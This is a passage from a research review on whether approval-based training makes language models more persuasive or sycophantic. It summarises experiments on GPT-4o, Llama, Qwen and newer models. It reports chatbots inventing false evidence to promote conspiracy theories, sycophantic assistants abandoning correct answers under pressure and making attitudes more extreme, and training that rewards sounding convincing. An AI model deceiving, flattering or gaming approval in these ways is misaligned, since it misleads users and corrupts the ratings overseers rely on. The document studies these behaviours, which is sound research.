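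Grok-3 fits that pattern. When told to use facts, it made 35 claims per conversation, fewer than half of them accurate, and scored 11.8 points. The newer version of GPT-4o made 28 claims, 62% of them accurate, and scored 15.4. The two models differ in many other ways, but making more claims, most of them inaccurate, was evidently not enough to make Grok-3 more persuasive.

Falsehood therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a persuasion technique. Training on human approval could also produce false claims if raters reward factual claims without checking them, even if no rater prefers false claims to true ones.

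### Two versions of GPT-4o

The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. In the table, "other instructions" covers the seven sets that did not tell the model to focus on facts and evidence.

| | August 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness (points) | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Claims per conversation, told to use facts | 10.9 | 27.8 |
| Claims per conversation, other instructions | 2.9 | 9.4 |
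| Share of claims rated accurate | 89% | 76% |
| "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100), told to use facts | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100), other instructions | 65.6 | 70.8 |

The first row implies a gap of about 3.2 points between the models as OpenAI supplied them. The researchers' headline figure of 3.5 also includes conversations in which their reward model chose the replies. By either figure, the later version's gain is about what the fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

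The extra claims could account for much of the gap. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer version made 17 more claims, which at that rate would account for 5.1 points, and the actual gap was 5.0. Under the other instructions, it made 6.5 more claims, which would account for 1.9 points of the 3.3-point gap, so something else probably contributed too.

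Approval-based training is a plausible but unproven explanation. If raters like informative answers and don't check them, training on their approval would probably produce a model that offers more facts, gets more of them wrong and leaves people feeling better informed. The later version also appeared about a month before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

But little is known about how the two versions differ. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* treats them as equal in size based on an outside estimate, attributes the gap to post-training, and describes developers' post-training methods as opaque. Post-training includes much besides training on human approval. OpenAI could have produced the same pattern by fine-tuning on longer example answers, or by making the model more willing to argue about politics. Both versions had presumably also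 had some approval-based training, in which case neither shows how the model would behave without it.

So the gap is only modest evidence for the inference. The gap is somewhat more likely if training on approval makes models persuasive, but it would not be surprising otherwise.

### Persuasive models that had no raters

Two comparisons in the same experiments point the other way. The researchers made ten of their models themselves by fine-tuning versions of Llama and Qwen (a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba) that had only learned to predict text. They fine-tuned them on 100,000 example conversations, with no raters and no reward model.

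The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about as much computing as outside estimates give for GPT-4o. In the first experiment it scored 8.7 points, against 8.4 for the August 2024 GPT-4o. Approval-based training therefore doesn't seem necessary for that level of persuasiveness. However, ChatGPT wrote the example conversations, so the model may have picked up some habits of an approval-trained system from them.

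The other comparison tested two versions of the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version with the researchers' own simple fine-tuning scored 6.3 points for persuasion, and the version with Alibaba's full post-training scored 8.7. This resembles the GPT-4o comparison, except that here the size and initial training are known to be the same. Yet the share of accurate claims rose from 74% to 82%. A developer's post-training can evidently make a model both more persuasive and more accurate, so a gain in persuasiveness alone doesn't show that the model has learned to win people over undeservedly.

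### Training on arguments that changed minds

A smaller experiment did change a model's weights using preference pairs, as approval-based training often does. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a dataset Anthropic published, and finally trained it on pairs of arguments from the same dataset.

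In each pair, both arguments supported the same claim. The "winner" was the one that had moved its reader's agreement further, by a margin of more than two points on the dataset's scale. Nobody had been asked which argument they liked. The method, identity preference optimization, is a variant of the direct preference optimization described earlier. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

(log [P(winner) / P₀(winner)] − log [P(loser) / P₀(loser)] − 1/(2τ))²

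P is the probability the model now gives an argument, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and τ controls how far the model may move from P₀. If τ is 0.5, one of the values the researchers tried, the quantity reaches zero when the winner's probability relative to the loser's is about 2.7 times what it was before this stage. Training for approval would use the same formula and differ only in the data, where the winners would be the arguments that raters preferred.

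The researchers randomly assigned 835 US participants to read texts from one of the three trained models, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each text. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Adding the preference pairs increased it by a further 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

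The two studies started with different models, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the larger study, where supervised fine-tuning did almost nothing and the reward model helped. The open models in the larger study could already hold a conversation and argue a case, whereas the model that Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned had most recently been trained to imitate conspiracy websites. Most of its improvement may have come from learning to write a normal argument.

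The null result for preference pairs is also weak evidence. With about 175 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. The reward model's gain of 2.3 points in the larger study is about 0.15 standard deviations, so this study could have missed an effect of similar size, though the two studies' standard deviations aren't strictly comparable. The pairs also came from the same arguments that the model had just been imitating, which left it less to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues themselves say that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

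There are other reasons not to rely on this experiment. The model was small, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis, which they said was an oversight. GPT-4 moved opinions no more than the neutral text did, even with persuasive instructions and personal details about each reader. In the larger study, by contrast, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points.

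### Training on one outcome and measuring the other

Testing whether approval and persuasion share a cause would require training a model on approval and measuring its persuasiveness, or training it on persuasiveness and measuring approval. Neither study ran the first test. Dalmiere and colleagues used attitude change both to choose their training pairs and to judge the result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes closer to the second, because participants rated their conversations afterwards. When the reward model chose the open models' replies for persuasiveness, persuasiveness rose by 2.3 points and agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" rose by 3.3. That agreement is close to approval, so the result supports the idea of a shared skill.

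The support is limited because the reward model had been trained to predict how informed people felt, and of the four ratings the researchers collected, they report training's effect only on that one. It is also the rating most closely tied to the number of facts in a conversation, so ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood might have changed differently. The rating and persuasiveness did not always move together, since supervised fine-tuning raised the rating by 1.2 points with no detectable gain in persuasiveness.

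Other work on training persuasive models doesn't compare persuasion with human approval. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can make models more persuasive, but the listener is another language model, which rates its agreement on a seven-point scale, so the study doesn't measure any person's opinion or approval. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a 2024 project by Singh and others that trained a small model to make text more persuasive, using 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, each pair from the same author. In each pair, the tweet with more likes was counted as more persuasive. Likes are a form of approval, so this method assumes the link between approval and persuasion that the second premise needs to establish.

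## Ratings, beliefs and actions measured on the same messages

Counting likes as persuasion makes sense only if the messages people approve of are also the ones that change their minds. Researchers can check this by measuring both approval and belief change for the same messages. Such studies also test the second half of the objection, that a chatbot can change someone's belief without winning their approval.

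### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated the probability that it was true from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the chatbot to promote or debunk the theory, and in three experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

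Unlike in most persuasion experiments, the right answer here was usually clear. Fact-checking software with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that promoted one was nearly always misleading someone.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards:

| | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, in the direction argued (points) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
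| Share of supporting claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Rating for new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Rating for strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Rating from adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a 1-to-7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The difference in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance, but the three ratings differed by 0.33 to 0.42 standard deviations, too much to be chance. Participants thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results. Promotion moved belief by 11.9 points and debunking by 12.9, and promotion again got higher ratings, by 0.28 to 0.38 standard deviations.

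Two chatbots had the same persuasion score, but the one that misled people got higher ratings. This is close to what gaming approval would look like, except that nobody trained a model on the ratings.

People seem to have been fairly content with the debunking chatbot, even though it moved them 12 points away from a theory they half believed. They rated its arguments well above the middle of the scale and found it more collaborative than adversarial. Only its score for new information fell slightly below the midpoint, and their trust in AI still rose. These results don't fit the objection's picture of an irritated user very well.

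However, the participants had agreed to discuss the theory, and the researchers had excluded anyone firmly committed to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a lecture about salt may be less patient. The experiments also didn't include a chatbot that simply chatted, so they can't show whether arguing lowered approval in both conditions. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking did worse because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunker had to challenge their judgement while the promoter affirmed it.

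Approval-based training would favour the promoter even though people liked both, because the reward model learns from comparisons. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen rating of a promoter's arguments is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a debunker's about 59% of the time. In the reward-model formula from the first section, a 59% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.37.

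That calculation uses ratings from people who each heard only one side. A rater who saw both arguments together might notice that they conflict, and might then prefer the debunker. This is roughly what Irving and colleagues hoped an opponent would achieve in a debate.

One sentence in the paper contradicts the rest of it. It reports that, across all four experiments, a combined rating was 0.23 standard deviations *higher* for debunking in conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions. The abstract, the first two experiments and the discussion all report higher ratings for promotion. By a rough calculation, debunking would have had to be rated about 0.8 standard deviations higher in the last two experiments to reverse the overall result. It seems more likely that the sentence has the direction wrong, but it still makes the finding that promotion was rated higher less secure.

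### What accuracy and correction changed

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still moved belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now moved it by only 4.6. The share of the promoter's supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8% in the previous experiment to 5.9%.

Persuasiveness dropped partly because the chatbot did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points across this 15% of conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of GPT-4o's without the instruction. It could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, so a rater or AI grader that checks an answer one claim at a time could approve a misleading answer in which nearly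 every claim is true.

The fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Most of them misled people when told to promote a theory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 89% false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

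The false beliefs were easy to correct. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new chatbot then rebutted the AI's false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

Participants rated the first chatbot before the second one corrected it. Professional raters usually also choose between answers without seeing a correction first. A developer who collected ratings after a correction might get quite different ones.

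Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking changed the stated likelihood of sharing about three times as much as promotion did, although the two changed private belief by nearly the same amount. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

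So although promotion and debunking changed belief equally, promotion got higher ratings and debunking led to more sharing. Yet people whose belief moved further also tended to change their posts more, with correlations of 0.41 among those who heard the promoter and 0.34 among those who heard the debunker. Two outcomes can be related across *people* even when one poorly predicts which *message* will do better on the other. Researchers who study health campaigns have argued about this distinction for years.

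### Messages that people judge convincing

A health campaign with several draft messages often asks a sample of people how convincing each one is and runs the one rated highest. Some researchers use such ratings instead of measuring persuasion, as *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* does for ads tailored to their readers. Both practices assume that the messages people judge convincing are the ones that persuade.

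In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had data on both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of the pairs, which he found was not significantly different from chance. A simple calculation that treats the pairs as independent gives a range of about 50 to 66%. O'Keefe also compared how messages ranked by rating and by effect in 35 studies, and the average correlation was −0.05, effectively zero.

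Defenders of the ratings cite a different correlation, from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007). Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and how it affected them. They concluded that the ratings were useful for choosing messages.

O'Keefe answered that 0.41 describes differences between people, but the campaign needs to know about differences between messages. An invented example shows how the two can differ. Two smokers see anti-smoking ad A and two others see ad B, and each pair includes one person who already wants to quit. The change is in their stated intention to quit, measured in points.

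| | Rating of A | Change after A | Rating of B | Change after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | 80 | 18 | 75 | 22 |
| Doesn't want to quit | 40 | 2 | 35 | 4 |
| Average | 60 | 10 | 55 | 13 |

Across the four smokers, the correlation between rating and change is 0.95. But ad A has the higher average rating and ad B has the larger effect, so a campaign that chose by ratings would run the less effective ad. The correlation arises because people who want to quit like anti-smoking ads and are also easier to persuade. In real data it could appear even if neither ad had any effect, because people who were already about to quit would rate the ads highly and then quit.

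Approval-based training poses the same kind of problem that the campaign faces. A correlation across raters doesn't show whether the response that wins a comparison is the more persuasive of the two, which is what matters here.

A later trial supports the defenders more directly. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, showed 1,514 American adolescents either vaping-prevention ads or control videos on several visits over three weeks. The adolescents who saw the ads rated them higher at the first visit than the control group rated its videos, and they were less susceptible to vaping at the end.

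This is an easy test, however, because real vaping-prevention ads ought to beat control videos on both measures. It doesn't show that the better of two competent ads would get higher ratings, and that comparison is closer to the one a rater makes between two fluent answers from the same model. The trial's more interesting result is that ratings of whether an ad would affect the viewer's behaviour accounted statistically for all of the ads' effect, whereas ratings of how well the ad held attention and made people think accounted for only a small part. Ratings may predict persuasion reasonably well if the question is specifically about that.

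Raters may do badly mainly because the differences they are trying to detect are so small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that different versions of a message usually differ only slightly in their effects, and not consistently. The AlphaGalileo press release *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a project that measured the effects of political messages and then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did little better than guessing.

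Ratings may track larger differences in persuasiveness better. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, ratings were higher for the real ads than for the control videos. So 58% may be too low when one answer is much more persuasive than the other, but about right when the two are similarly persuasive.

For those similar answers, a rate close to chance is a problem for the premise of a shared skill. Knowing which of two messages is more persuasive also raises the probability that people rate it as more convincing only from 50% to 58%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Even that figure comes from ratings of convincingness, which is presumably closer to persuasion than a general thumbs-up is.

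Training on such ratings would teach a model to *sound* convincing to raters. If its answers got no better, that could still be gaming, but the model's persuasion score might hardly change, so someone relying on that score to detect gaming could miss it.

Training uses a great many comparisons, so even a slight link between approval and persuasion would add up if it were real and always pointed the same way. O'Keefe's 58% is consistent with such a link, but his average correlation of −0.05 suggests there isn't one.

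### Changing attitudes and getting signatures

A thumbs-up is a small action, so it matters whether persuasion scores predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments on this, conducted in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, chatbots tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page and entered their name and email address.

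Compared with a neutral chat, the chatbots raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised the share who directed money to the organization behind the petition, by 11.3 and 6.1 points. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then asked whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The table shows correlations across those conditions and strategies, including correlations with how much participants said they had learned.

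| Correlation between | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

On these figures, persuasion scores barely predicted signatures, but the correlations are based on only 15 and eight points. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the correlations in the first row run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Random error in each condition's estimate would also pull the correlations towards zero. The data therefore don't justify calling persuasion scores and signatures "uncorrelated".

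A good deal of earlier evidence suggests that attitude change and action are related. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared the effects of 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found the relative effectiveness of messages "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So O'Keefe, the leading critic of asking people which message is convincing, is fairly optimistic about using measured attitude change to predict action. Given this evidence, 23 conditions from two experiments are not enough to show that attitude change and action are generally unrelated.

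The result for one strategy is harder to dismiss. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the chatbot combine all the strategies. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in the first experiment, where the facts-and-evidence instructions had nearly three times the effect of the others on support for the petition but about the same effect on signing. They then registered their analysis of the role of information before the second experiment.

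Facts still produced signatures. All eight strategies worked, and the worst did about two-thirds as well as the best. But the strategies ranked differently on signatures than on persuasion scores. A campaign that chose its strategy by persuasion score would have picked the one that got the fewest people to sign.

The researchers' explanation is that the chatbots changed attitudes and increased signing in different groups of people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, and signing increased mostly among those who already had. A supporter has little room to become more supportive but may not have signed anything yet. This resembles the amateur poet's thumbs-up, because the person already had a favourable opinion and the chatbot only had to prompt an action.

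Ratings of a chatbot can also change without much effect on behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments with charity appeals in which altering a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. The study therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measures changes in belief and behaviour separately.

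The strongest evidence for a shared skill is the correlation of 0.87 between how much participants felt they had learned and how much their attitudes changed, which the second experiment nearly repeated. Feeling that one has learned something is close to approval, and the correlation held across chatbots and strategies, as O'Keefe asked for. It probably arose because the conditions differed in how much information the chatbot supplied, and more information raises both measures. In the conspiracy experiments, the conditions differed mainly in whether the chatbot affirmed or challenged what the participant half believed, and ratings differed but persuasiveness did not.

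A persuasion score may therefore predict approval fairly well when one answer simply contains more facts than another, but poorly when the answers differ in how agreeable they are. Even on the same messages, persuasion scores did not predict which chatbot people would rate more highly or which strategy would get the most signatures. An ordinary thumbs-up differs even more from a persuasion score, since it usually comes from someone who asked for help and whom nobody was trying to persuade.

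## Assistants that agree with users: approval without changed opinions

According to the objection, an assistant can win approval by agreeing with people, without changing their beliefs. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this by comparing assistants that agree with users to assistants that don't, and recording what people thought of the assistant and what they believed afterwards.

### Four versions of one assistant

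Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only for a good reason. They told a mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and a strongly sycophantic version never to contradict the user. The unmodified version had no added instructions.

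The researchers first tested the versions on standard sets of questions. In one test, the model answered a question and a simulated user then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Next, 200 people in the US each discussed three proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement and their confidence on five-point scales.

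| | Objective | Unmodified | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

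Without pressure, all four versions got 53 to 54% of the questions right on a general-knowledge test. The instructions therefore changed how readily the model abandoned its answers under pressure but had little effect on its underlying accuracy.

Participants gave the objective version the worst ratings. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the unmodified version for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. It also scored below both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. But people changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions.

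That seems to fit the objection, since approval differed and the frequency of opinion change did not, but 200 people is a small sample for establishing that two rates are equal. Roughly calculated, the objective version's rate of opinion change could be anywhere from 13 percentage points below the unmodified version's to 9 points above it. The true range is somewhat wider, because each person contributed up to three discussions.

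A bigger problem is that the two assistants seem to have changed equally many opinions but in different directions. Compared with the unmodified version, the objective one left people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals. A five-point scale has four steps, so this is about 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, roughly as large as GPT-4o's persuasive effects in the previous experiments.

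The most likely explanation is that many participants already favoured the proposals, so the unmodified model encouraged them while the objective one pointed out problems. The lower rate of movement away from neutral fits this explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. Naveed and Fain had no comparison group that chatted about something else, so it is unclear which of the two versions changed people's opinions. If the objective one did, their study is also an example of the objection's other claim, that changing someone's mind can lower approval.

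### Whether the lower ratings were deserved

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on separate tasks. The participants discussed policies, which have no answers that can be marked right or wrong, so their ratings don't show that they would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The gap between 81.9% and 59.6% does show that the better-liked model was less reliable on the accuracy task, which is a reason to worry about using ratings to judge reliability.

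A second experiment did measure something like quality. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that didn't know which version had helped scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.29 with the unmodified one, and final quality did not differ detectably. So on this task, the objective version had no clear advantage that a rater could have overlooked. But the emails were easy, and 64% of the writers described their English as advanced, so there may have been little that better feedback could improve.

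More sycophancy didn't win more approval either. The unmodified model already had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 out of 5, and neither sycophantic version did significantly better on any of the three ratings. Training on such ratings would move a blunt model towards the unmodified model's manner, but might not make it much more sycophantic than that. It wouldn't prevent further sycophancy either, since the strongly sycophantic version got about the same ratings in these discussions even though it gave up most of its correct answers under pressure.

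The objective version was also instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Participants may have disliked its bluntness or short replies rather than its disagreement.

### Changing the wording and keeping the verdict

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose replies that said the poster was. To separate manner from judgement, they had language models rewrite each reply to be more receptive without changing its verdict. Being more receptive meant acknowledging the other person's view, hedging and stressing points of agreement. Then 200 participants each compared five originals with their rewrites.

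On a seven-point quality scale, the rewrites of human replies scored 1.50 points higher than the originals. The rewrites of AI replies scored only 0.13 points higher, probably because the AI originals were already much more receptive than the human ones. The rewrites were about the same length as the originals, so length can't explain the preference. Among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, the rewrites of human replies still scored 1.66 points higher, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it either.

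So wording alone can raise approval a good deal when the original is harsh, even though the verdict stays the same. But the participants were bystanders, and people told that they themselves had behaved badly might care less about the phrasing. This also isn't clearly gaming, because the higher ratings may have been deserved. Participants expected the person who posted to be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and advice that people listen to is usually more useful.

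It is also hard to say how much the objective version's manner lowered its ratings. Manner could explain the whole gap if that version was about as blunt as a Reddit commenter, but would explain very little if it was closer to an ordinary chatbot.

Changing a model's manner can also change its judgement. Isley and colleagues had models judge the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means that the user's involvement made no difference overall, and a higher score means that the model judged the user more leniently. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote an answer and then reworded it, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. Raters who reward a considerate manner may therefore also get some deference, although this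 experiment changed only the models' instructions.

### Agreement that makes people surer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to the claim that agreeing with users doesn't change their beliefs. In three experiments, 2,405 people received replies that either approved or disapproved of their actions in a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the same Reddit forum, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

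The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after endorsing replies than after disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, style also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
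| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received endorsing replies gave higher quality ratings than people who received disapproving ones, but the two groups' beliefs also differed, by roughly two to three times as much as their ratings. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

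In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how highly they rated the replies, whereas endorsement affected both. This suggests that people like agreement itself and not only the friendly tone that often comes with it, although warmth is not quite the same as receptiveness.

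It is less certain that the endorsing replies were wrong. For the imagined conflicts, they could be checked only against the forum's verdict, which people can reasonably dispute. In the study by Isley and colleagues, 27% of the time participants thought the poster was not in the wrong, even though both the top Reddit comment and an AI model's rating put the poster in the wrong. For the real conflicts, there was no verdict to check the replies against.

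The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they don't show whether endorsement made people surer, disapproving replies made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as mild endorsement, which makes such a condition hard to create.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared agreement with neutrality. They gave every assistant the same instructions on tone and removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies in a second pass. In their longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. Those with the agreeing assistant found it more helpful and understanding than those with the neutral assistant found theirs,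 but they were not detectably more certain of their views. They were more certain than those with the challenging assistant, which suggests that some of the difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came from the comparison assistant's disapproval.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people supports the same conclusion. People who discussed a conflict once with an agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one.

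Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 people to try all three assistants, without labels, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. If the other two split the rest about evenly, the reward-model formula implies that people would prefer the agreeing assistant to either of the others about 70% of the time. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

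This is the best evidence that approval can rise without beliefs changing. It isn't conclusive, because a small effect on certainty could have gone undetected. In a shorter experiment with 391 people, participants also rated the agreeing assistant 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. This rating doesn't measure belief directly, but it makes it less likely that there was no effect at all.

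### Facts and validation

Chatbots that agree with users do seem to strengthen their political opinions, even compared with a neutral conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or an unmodified GPT-4o. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

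Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Unmodified GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the increase in extremity may require more agreement than a chatbot offers by default.

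These changes are small compared with the 8 to 13 points that chatbots achieve when they argue for an assigned position. This may be partly because someone who already agrees has less room to agree more strongly.

The third experiment is more informative about approval. The researchers tested validating and questioning chatbots, each with and without facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the questioning one. Without facts, the researchers detected no difference in how extreme the two groups' attitudes were. But how much people enjoyed the conversation depended mostly on validation.

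This may also explain why Rathje and colleagues found an effect on certainty while Ibrahim and colleagues did not. A chatbot that agrees with a user about gun control can supply statistics for that side, but fewer statistics exist about whether to end a friendship. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

Participants described the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. A developer who asked users to rate a chatbot's fairness would therefore probably have rewarded the validating chatbots, even though they were one-sided.

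### Why a persuasion score misses this

In the following invented example, a chatbot agrees with one person who supports a new tax and with another who opposes it. Support for the tax is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before | After | Change in support | Change in distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 80 | 86 | +6 | +6 |
| Opponent | 20 | 14 | −6 | +6 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 | +6 |

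The effect is zero when scored as movement towards an assigned position, because the two changes cancel out. But both people now hold their original view more strongly, and the gap between them has grown from 60 points to 72. The change shows up when researchers measure extremity, as Rathje and colleagues did, or the gap between people who began on opposite sides, which is how *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines polarization.

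Changing how persuasion experiments calculate their effects would not be enough, because the chatbots in them rarely just agree with users. A chatbot assigned a position cannot simply take the user's side. Agreement scales also do not measure changes in certainty. A person who answers 80 before and after the conversation may have gone from fairly sure to completely sure, but the experiment would record no effect.

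One persuasion experiment did look for sycophancy. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK answered on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position. Another AI model later classified each conversation as sycophantic or not.

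The assigned positions moved opinions by 0.96 points towards "not far enough" and 0.38 points towards "too far". Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (estimate −0.05 points, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.5 to 0.4). But it was associated with enjoying the conversation more, feeling that the AI shared one's views and finding the AI more persuasive. O'Keefe similarly found that people are poor judges of which message persuades.

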